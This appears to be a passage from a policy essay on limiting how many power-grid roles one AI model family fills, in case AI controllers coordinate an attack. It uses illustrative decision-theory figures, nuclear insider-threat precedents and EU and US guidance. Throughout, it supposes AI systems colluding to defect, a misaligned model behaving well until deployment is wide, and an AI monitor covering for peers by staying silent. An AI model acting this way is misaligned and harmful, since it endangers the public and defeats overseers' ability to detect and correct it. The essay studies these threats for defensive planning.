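The fallback cuts the loss by 60% whether coordination is full or partial, because people can restore service in either case. Using unrelated models doesn't reduce the loss if all the model families join the attack, but it cuts the loss by two thirds if coordination is partial. The fallback is therefore much better under full coordination and slightly worse under partial coordination. Defenders can use any of three decision rules to choose between them.

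Under the worst-case rule, the owner picks the option with the smallest maximum loss. That is the fallback, which has a maximum loss of 40. Using unrelated models has a maximum loss of 100, the same as doing nothing.

Under the expected-loss rule, the owner weights each loss by its probability. Let p be the probability that coordination would be full if the systems defected. The expected losses are

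fallback: 40p + 24(1 − p) = 24 + 16p

unrelated models: 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p

Unrelated models have the lower expected loss only if 64p is less than 4, so p must be below 6.25%. At 1%, their expected loss is 20.8, compared with 24.2 for the fallback. At 20%, it is 36, compared with 27.2. The chance that the systems defect at all affects whether either measure is worth its price, but not which is better. Bier and Gutfraind caution that an average may be a poor guide to rare, very damaging events, and a society might not recover from a loss of 100 as it would from two losses of 50.

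The owner can apply the minimax regret rule without assigning probabilities. An option's regret is how much more the owner loses with it than with the best option for what actually happened. The owner picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Measure | Regret under full coordination | Regret under partial coordination | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 | 60 |
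| Manual fallback | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Unrelated models | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The fallback is clearly the better choice. An owner who chose it and then faced a poorly coordinated attack would be only 4 units worse off than with unrelated models, whereas choosing unrelated models and then facing a well-coordinated attack would leave the owner 60 units worse off than with the fallback.

### How much the answer depends on the numbers

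The 60% saving from the fallback is the most important guess. It could easily be too high, because people who have not run a plant by hand for ten years may do it badly. The next table changes that saving and keeps the figures for unrelated models the same.

| Share of the loss that the fallback prevents | Worst-case choice | Minimax regret choice | Unrelated models have the lower expected loss if p is below |
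|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Fallback | Fallback | Never |
| 60% | Fallback | Fallback | 6% |
| 50% | Fallback | Fallback | 17% |
| 30% | Fallback | Fallback | 42% |
| 20% | Fallback | Unrelated models | 58% |

The worst-case rule favours the fallback even if it prevents only 1% of the loss. The owner would then accept an expected loss of about 59 instead of 20 under partial coordination to reduce the worst loss from 100 to 99. Few people would knowingly make that trade. The minimax regret rule avoids it by switching to unrelated models when the fallback prevents less than a quarter of the loss.

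Minimax regret has its own flaw, since adding an option that the owner rejects can change which of the others they buy. The fallback that prevents 30% of the loss leaves a loss of 70 under full coordination or 42 under partial coordination. Its largest regret is 22, compared with 30 for unrelated models, so the owner buys the fallback. Suppose a vendor then offers an AI recovery system that leaves no loss under partial coordination but joins the attack under full coordination and raises the loss to 150. The owner rejects it because its largest regret is 80. But because the recovery system would leave no loss under partial coordination, the fallback's largest regret rises to 42, and the owner now buys unrelated models.

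The loss of 100 for unrelated models under full coordination is also a guess. If one family usually refused to join even then, cutting the loss to 70, unrelated models would have the lower expected loss whenever p was below about 12%.

A longer time horizon, however, favors the fallback. Suppose p is 2% this year and rises by one percentage point a year. Unrelated models are better for the first five years. Over thirty years, p averages 16.5%, and the fallback is better if defection is equally likely in every year. An owner could switch model suppliers later at moderate cost, but might not be able to build a fallback quickly once it was needed.

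### How nuclear regulators limit the attacker

Nuclear regulators avoid planning for an unlimited attacker by writing a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one in its rules since 1979 and revises it as threats change.

The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes attackers who have military skills, are willing to die and know which equipment to hit. They may arrive in several groups through several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from inside, and they may time a vehicle bomb to go off with the assault. The regulation also includes "an internal threat" and a cyberattack. The public text gives no number of attackers or insiders. Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), states should treat a design basis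 threat as sensitive information.

Regulators therefore assume an attack that is competent and well coordinated but limited in its means. The IAEA lets each state decide how to balance caution against cost and disruption to the plant's work. The state's contingency plan covers threats beyond the design basis, and the plant's operator may still have a role in it.

A grid owner could treat AI in the same way. The design basis might be a coordinated attack by every instance of one model family with access to the owner's equipment. An attack by several families together, or on the power, telephone and payment systems at once, would be beyond the design basis and would need a government plan. This limits spending without assuming that the attackers will make mistakes. It also makes the plan depend on which systems can reach which equipment, which the owner can check, instead of on how AI systems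 would behave.

Such limits can come under pressure, as a current dispute shows. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed replacing "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance". The commission had decided in 2016 that the two were equivalent and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. The proposal would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each reactor site and let plants rely on outside police, in some cases with the commission's approval. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate.

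Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the aim of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed changes to nuclear plant security was "simply to save reactor owners money" (*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, 2026). The proposal would still require plants' security programmes to detect and stop attackers. Companies that profit from AI controllers would have similar reasons to argue for a weaker design basis threat.

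One part of the proposal would suit AI well. A plant would escape most of the rules on physical security if it could show that the design basis attacker could not cause a release of radiation above the safety limits, even without guards, alarms or action by staff. The separate rules on computer security would still apply. A plant that relies on such active measures would have to make sure they work when needed. A grid regulator could similarly ask less of a power plant that no command from an AI system could seriously damage.

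### Insiders who work together

An AI system that runs a plant resembles an employee more than an intruder, because it has access, authority and knowledge of the site. According to the IAEA's *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020), insiders have at least one of these advantages and can use them to pick the weakest target and the best moment, or to spread their preparations over a long period.

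The IAEA guide says that insiders may collude, but that it is hard to write scenarios for every combination of insiders. Ten controllers can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. The guide suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as surveillance and dividing up access and information. For AI, that would mean checking what each controller can see, send and operate, without trying to guess every plot.

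In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) warn against assuming that insider conspiracies are impossible. Many nuclear security systems plan for only one insider, and in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. In 1998, a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her.

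The 10% figure is higher than the 6% threshold in the fallback example, but the two are only loosely comparable. Coordination between two bodyguards falls far short of full coordination, but copies of one model have much more in common than two colleagues do.

Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together, which should have protected it unless both were dishonest. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of both managers and left with £26 million. The rule depended on the managers not failing for the same reason, and the kidnapping gave them both the same reason to open the vault. If two copies of a model have to approve each other's commands, a shared flaw in their training could similarly make both approve a harmful one.

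Bunn and Sagan also caution against expecting too much from warnings. A study of insider computer sabotage found that 97% of the culprits had already worried supervisors or colleagues, and that their organisations had ignored the signs. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

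Bunn and Sagan recommend that security systems offer substantial protection against even a small group of insiders wherever possible, but they do not ask managers to prepare for the whole staff conspiring. That limit is much harder to justify for copies of one model, which may not need to recruit each other.

### How grid planners decide which losses to survive

Grid planners set limits by how many components fail and whether the failures have a common cause. Sundar and colleagues explain the usual notation, N − k, in which N is the number of components and k is the number lost at about the same time. A grid with N − 1 security can withstand the loss of any one component. Checking every larger combination soon becomes impractical, because a grid with 5,000 lines has about 12.5 million pairs of lines and nearly 21 billion sets of three.

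Planners therefore choose which combinations to study. The North American planning standard, TPL-001, requires the grid to perform acceptably after a single loss and after certain double losses, such as two circuits on the same towers. Planners must also study more extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation or the loss of two power stations to a successful cyberattack. If such an event would cause cascading failures, they must consider ways to reduce the risk, but they don't have to make the grid able to withstand the event.

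The European Union's operating rules, adopted in 2017, distinguish multiple failures that share a cause from those that don't. Operators must prepare for multiple failures with a shared cause if conditions make them much more likely than usual or if their effects would be severe.

These rules could cover AI with little change if planners treated a shared model as a common cause of failure, like a shared tower. They would then add the loss of all ten plants that use one controller to the list of events they study. They would not have to decide whether a bad update or a deliberate attack was more likely, because the grid would lose the same power either way. A deliberate attack could still do more harm if it came at the worst hour or interfered with the recovery, so a simultaneous trip is the minimum to study.

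### Measures that work however well the systems coordinate

A grid owner can take some measures that reduce the loss even if every AI system with access joins the attack, and others that work only if some systems abstain, attack early or have different goals.

| Measure | How it helps | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful even under full coordination** | | |
| Manual operation | People run the plant without AI | Trained staff, and instruments that AI cannot falsify |
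| Islanding | The grid splits into areas that can run alone | Enough local power, and switches outside AI control |
| Spare parts | Crews replace damaged equipment sooner | Parts that fit, and people who can install them |
| Limits in hardware | Devices block commands that would wreck equipment | Settings that software cannot change |
| **Dependent on imperfect coordination** | | |
| Monitoring | People learn of an attack before most systems join | An early mover, and a quick response |
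| Staggered updates | A bad version shows itself at one plant first | A fault that appears during the trial |
| Unrelated models | Some plants keep running | Families that do not defect together |

No measure in the upper group is enough alone. A device that stops a turbine from spinning too fast will prevent an AI system from destroying it, but ten plants can all shut down without exceeding any limit. Engineers cannot block the shutdown command, because a plant must be able to stop quickly in an emergency. With hardware limits, an attack therefore causes hours of lost power instead of weeks of repairs, and the grid needs islanding and manual operation to get through those hours. Spare transformers help only if the attack destroys transformers.

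These measures also lose their value if the owner puts AI in charge of them. For example, an AI system that manages the warehouse could send spare parts to the wrong place. The IAEA guide recommends keeping the files needed to restore sensitive computer systems in a separate area with controlled access. A grid owner could apply the same principle to the switches, manuals and instruments that people would need after a defection.

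The measures in the lower group are still useful. Updating one plant a week would expose a version that fails on its first day before it reached the other nine. But it would do nothing about a misaligned model that behaved well until every plant was running it, and security fixes would reach the last plant nine weeks after the first. Monitoring may be cheap if the plants already record what their controllers do, but its value depends on people acting on the records. Limiting how many roles one model holds also belongs in this group, because it helps only if other models do not join the attack.

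For equipment that will last decades, the owner should assume the worst case that access allows, which is that all instances of one family that can reach the grid act together, including any that manage the recovery. Once the grid can survive that, expected loss is a better guide to cheaper, reversible measures. In the example, suppose p is 20% and the fallback would also prevent 60% of whatever loss remained with unrelated models. If the systems defected, the fallback would save about 41 units on average. Adding unrelated models would save another 13, about a third as much, which may still be a good deal if a second supplier costs little.

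An owner who cannot yet afford the fallback can make it easier to add later. Bier and Gutfraind compare this to buying an option, and note that navies may design warships to take extra defences later if enemies get better weapons. By contrast, many internet-connected devices are hard for their owners to upgrade. In a new power plant, leaving space and wiring for manual controls would probably cost far less than rebuilding the control room after AI systems had learned to coordinate.

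## Which assumption to use when giving roles to AI

A grid owner who hardens a substation makes one large purchase and lives with it for decades. Giving roles to AI is more flexible, since the owner can hand over one plant, watch it for a year and then decide about the next. But an owner who keeps people in a role that AI would do better loses the improvement every year, whereas a spare transformer doesn't make the grid run worse. Each role given to AI also adds to the access that a joint attack could use, while hardening reduces the damage that AI systems could do with the access they have.

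Taking a role back from AI may be harder than giving it away. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other American and allied agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed.

### Ten roles and a limit of five

Suppose a regional grid has ten roles that AI could fill. If the AI systems in five of them attack the grid at once, the harm is serious but manageable, but if those in six do, it is catastrophic. Using the best model instead of people saves 10 units a year in each role, and using an unrelated second model saves 8.

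| Who fills the ten roles | Most roles turned if only copies of one model act together | Most roles turned if all AI systems act together | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model in all ten | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Two unrelated models, five roles each | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Best model in five, people in five | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Using one model in all ten roles is unsafe under either assumption. Dividing the roles between two models is safe if only copies of the same model act together, but unsafe if all AI systems do. Keeping people in five of the roles is safe under both assumptions. However, it gives up half the saving, whereas using a second model gives up a tenth.

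If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a second model costs 10 units a year, adding the model is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Replacing the second model with people costs another 40 units a year, which is worthwhile only if the chance of both families defecting together is above 0.4% a year. Nobody knows either probability, but justifying a second model takes much less evidence than justifying keeping people in half the roles.

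Defenders can also assume that only some AI systems would attack together. If they split ten roles evenly among five unrelated model families, any two families that joined forces would hold only four roles, although three would hold six. If they split the same ten roles among only three or four families, some pair would always hold at least six. But the fifth-best model may be much worse than the best, and models from different developers already share many of their errors.

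The owner should also leave a margin, because the limit is only an estimate. If five roles were enough for a catastrophe, the second and third plans in the table would both fail. The owner could also miscount the model's roles, because people may run a plant using forecasts from the same model that runs the other plants, and some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in. CISA and its partners recommend that owners require suppliers to disclose how their products use AI, and that they negotiate terms for switching it off. Without that disclosure, an owner could unknowingly exceed the limit.

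### Between full trust and worst-case motives

A limit of five roles works whatever the systems want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of measure option control (shaping what an AI system can do), as opposed to motivation control (shaping what it wants). In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he complains that people discussing alignment focus too much on two extremes: AI that people could trust with almost any amount of power, and safeguards that would hold even if AI had the worst possible motives.

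Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects AI to need a similar mixture. He accepts that the extremes offer extra comfort and are simpler to analyse.

Carlsmith's framework for when an AI system would go rogue includes much the same odds, gains and losses as the earlier rule for joining an attack. It also includes the system's dislike of what it would have to do along the way, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. For example, a system may dislike lying or cutting off a hospital's power even if the plan succeeds.

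Adding inhibition to the joining rule raises the threshold. Let I be the cost to the system of carrying out its part, whether or not the attack succeeds. Joining is then worthwhile only if

p > (L + I)/(G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 4, an inhibition of I = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If I is at least as large as G, the system should not join even if it is certain of success.

The owner can combine several moderate measures. Limiting each family's roles makes an attack less likely to succeed, a manual fallback reduces what the attackers would gain, and training may strengthen the AI systems' inhibitions. However, Carlsmith notes that if AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways, they would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a way that avoided their inhibitions. These measures therefore work best while a successful attack is still difficult.

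Carlsmith also distinguishes coordinated power-seeking, in which AI systems work together, from uncoordinated power-seeking, in which they go rogue independently. Independent defection poses little threat to the two-model plan. Suppose each family has a 1% chance of defecting in any year, and people need a month to replace one that does. The chance that the second family defects within a month of the first is about one in 60,000 a year, far below the 0.4% at which keeping people in five roles becomes worthwhile. Almost all the danger comes from a shared trigger or an agreement between the families.

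Problems of trust and bargaining could prevent AI systems from reaching an agreement, but Carlsmith is still worried because he expects people to rely increasingly on some powerful AI systems to keep others in check. That arrangement could fail through either kind of power-seeking.

### Four tests for each role

So far the ten roles have been interchangeable, but some real roles are much more dangerous than others. An owner could choose the assumption for each role by asking whether people can reverse the harm, whether the role helps other systems defect, whether it includes detecting or stopping such systems, and whether people could take over in time.

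| Role | Can people reverse the harm? | Does it help others to defect? | Does it detect or stop them? | Could people take over in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Usually | Not directly | No | Yes |
| Running one plant with trained staff on site | Usually | No | No | Yes |
| Installing updates on every controller | Perhaps not | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| Watching the controllers for defection | Depends on what it misses | Yes, by staying silent | Yes | Only if people are watching too |
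| Restoring power after a blackout | Not if people die waiting | Yes, by prolonging the damage | Yes | Only if they have practised |

An AI system that installs updates could change what every controller does, so in the count of ten it should be treated as all the roles it can alter. Giving the job of installing updates to a second model would not bring the count below six.

Monitoring needs the worst-case assumption for a different reason. Owners who expect only partial coordination are relying partly on some AIs moving early and giving them a warning. An AI monitor that joined the plot would not report those early movers, so owners can't use the hope of a warning to justify giving an AI the monitoring job.

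The time people need to take over depends on how many systems fail at once. Suppose it takes four trained people to run a plant by hand, and the company has twelve such people. If it drills one plant at a time, every plant will pass, but in a joint attack the company could take back only three plants. How quickly people notice also matters. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

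### Whether to reserve the worst case for roles that fail

Applying the worst-case assumption to all ten roles would keep people in half of them, including roles where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. Applying it only to the roles that fail a test keeps more of the benefit. If two roles fail, such as updates and monitoring, people would keep those two and the two models would each take four of the others, saving 72 units a year instead of 50.

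But if both families attacked, they would hold eight roles, more than enough to cause a catastrophe. The plan is safe under full coordination only if people can take back three of those roles before the harm becomes catastrophic. The company's twelve trained people could only just manage that, provided nobody was ill and the systems had not locked them out. If they took back only two, the remaining six would still be enough for a catastrophe. The plan therefore keeps more of the saving, but the company has to spend some of the extra money on staff and practice.

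A bigger weakness is that roles that each pass every test can still be dangerous together. An AI system that controls one electric-car charger can do very little harm. A million 7-kilowatt chargers switching on together would add 7,000 megawatts of demand, about a tenth of the load on the large regional grid that Salmeron and colleagues studied. Besides testing each role, defenders therefore need to limit the total that any one family controls.

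Owners may also underestimate the risks of their own roles, or fail to imagine how a system could misuse them. For example, an AI that forecasts electricity demand has no access to any switch, but if it predicted a mild evening before a cold snap, too few power plants might be running. A second forecast from a simple statistical program would catch a large error.

This approach can still make use of AI's ability to monitor. The owner could add an AI monitor that can raise an alarm but cannot cancel one raised by a person or a simple instrument. If the monitor defected by staying silent, the owner would be no worse off than without it, as long as people had kept watching. It could still raise so many false alarms that people stopped responding, so somebody would have to check how often its alarms were correct.

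On balance, it is better to assume the worst case only for roles that fail, as long as the owner also limits each family's total and repeats the joint drill as staff and systems change. Otherwise, the owner would be safer keeping people in five roles.

### What rules and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),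 a timeline its researchers update.

The exemption for older systems could make joint failure more likely because it gives operators a reason to buy more copies of the system they already use. If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit of an AI system before the duties apply, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A new rival system must comply from the start. Public authorities, however, must bring their older systems into compliance by August 2030.

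The duties may also miss some of the roles that fail the four tests. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes draft guidelines that the European Commission opened for comment until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure and its operator has official status as a critical entity. AI that watches grid data for signs of instability or supervises another safety system would count. AI that only optimises the grid or monitors its cybersecurity would not, even though a security monitor might be the first to notice a defection.

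The rules do cover some interactions between systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that the Act requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to faults, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Backup plans are one way to achieve this. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, reports that the draft guidelines would assess connected AI agents as a single system. Neither limits how many separate operators can depend on the same model. If ten companies each ran one unconnected copy, each could comply even though one model filled all ten roles in the region.

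The American and allied guidance of December 2025 is voluntary but closer to the four tests. CISA and its partners say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. They advise owners to limit AI's active control unless a person is in the loop, and to ensure every process can return to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network. They mention that closer links between automated actions increase the risk of cascading failure, but they don't seem to consider separate AI systems failing together.

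In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced further guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. As TinyFish, an AI company, quotes it, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The law firm Reed Smith says the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together. This covers a team of agents assembled by one organisation, but copies of an agent in ten organisations that nobody expected to interact are a different problem.

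Regulators could fill this gap without predicting whether AI systems would plot. If operators had to report which model family fills each important role, a regulator could add up the reports and see when a region was approaching its limit. The same figures would be useful if a supplier sent out a bad update.

### Objections to limiting AI's roles

Competition could weaken the limits. A company that keeps people in five roles gives up 50 units a year compared with a rival that uses the best model everywhere. If ten companies own one plant each, the problem is harder to see. Each saves 10 units by adopting the best model, and the sixth company to adopt it may not know that five others already have.

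A rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of ignoring the limit. Cheaper rules would probably last longer. Requiring a second model costs the region 10 units, so companies would gain a fifth as much from defeating that requirement as from defeating a rule that kept five roles for people. But such rules apply only within a country's borders, and a military that fears a faster enemy may reject any limit. Probably only an agreement that both sides could check could persuade it to accept one.

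Another objection is that handing over roles in stages may give the owner false confidence. A misaligned model waiting for a better chance to attack could behave as well as an aligned one for five years in five roles. An owner who took that record as proof of loyalty could then give the model the sixth role it needed to attack.

Expansion should depend on what the systems could do, not only on how they have behaved. Suppose new manual controls mean that a catastrophe would take eight roles instead of six. The owner could then let one family hold seven, even if the whole family might be misaligned. If nothing has made the grid more robust, five years of good behavior do not justify adding a sixth role. This rule will sometimes hold back a trustworthy model, and will continue to do so until people find a better way to check whether models are aligned.

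Too much caution can also kill people. Suppose the ten roles were in ambulance dispatch, and AI saved 20 more lives a year in each than human dispatchers did. Keeping people in five of them would lead to 100 more deaths every year, even if no catastrophe ever came. If a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, keeping humans in those five roles is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

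This is a strong reason not to apply the worst-case assumption everywhere, though it is weaker where AI can advise people without replacing them. If human dispatchers who used AI advice saved 80% of the extra lives, keeping them in charge would mean 20 more deaths a year, and a risk of 0.02% would be enough to justify it. But the dispatchers would need to be able to notice bad advice and overrule it. If they approved whatever the AI suggested, the AI would in practice hold those five roles, and the limit would offer no protection.
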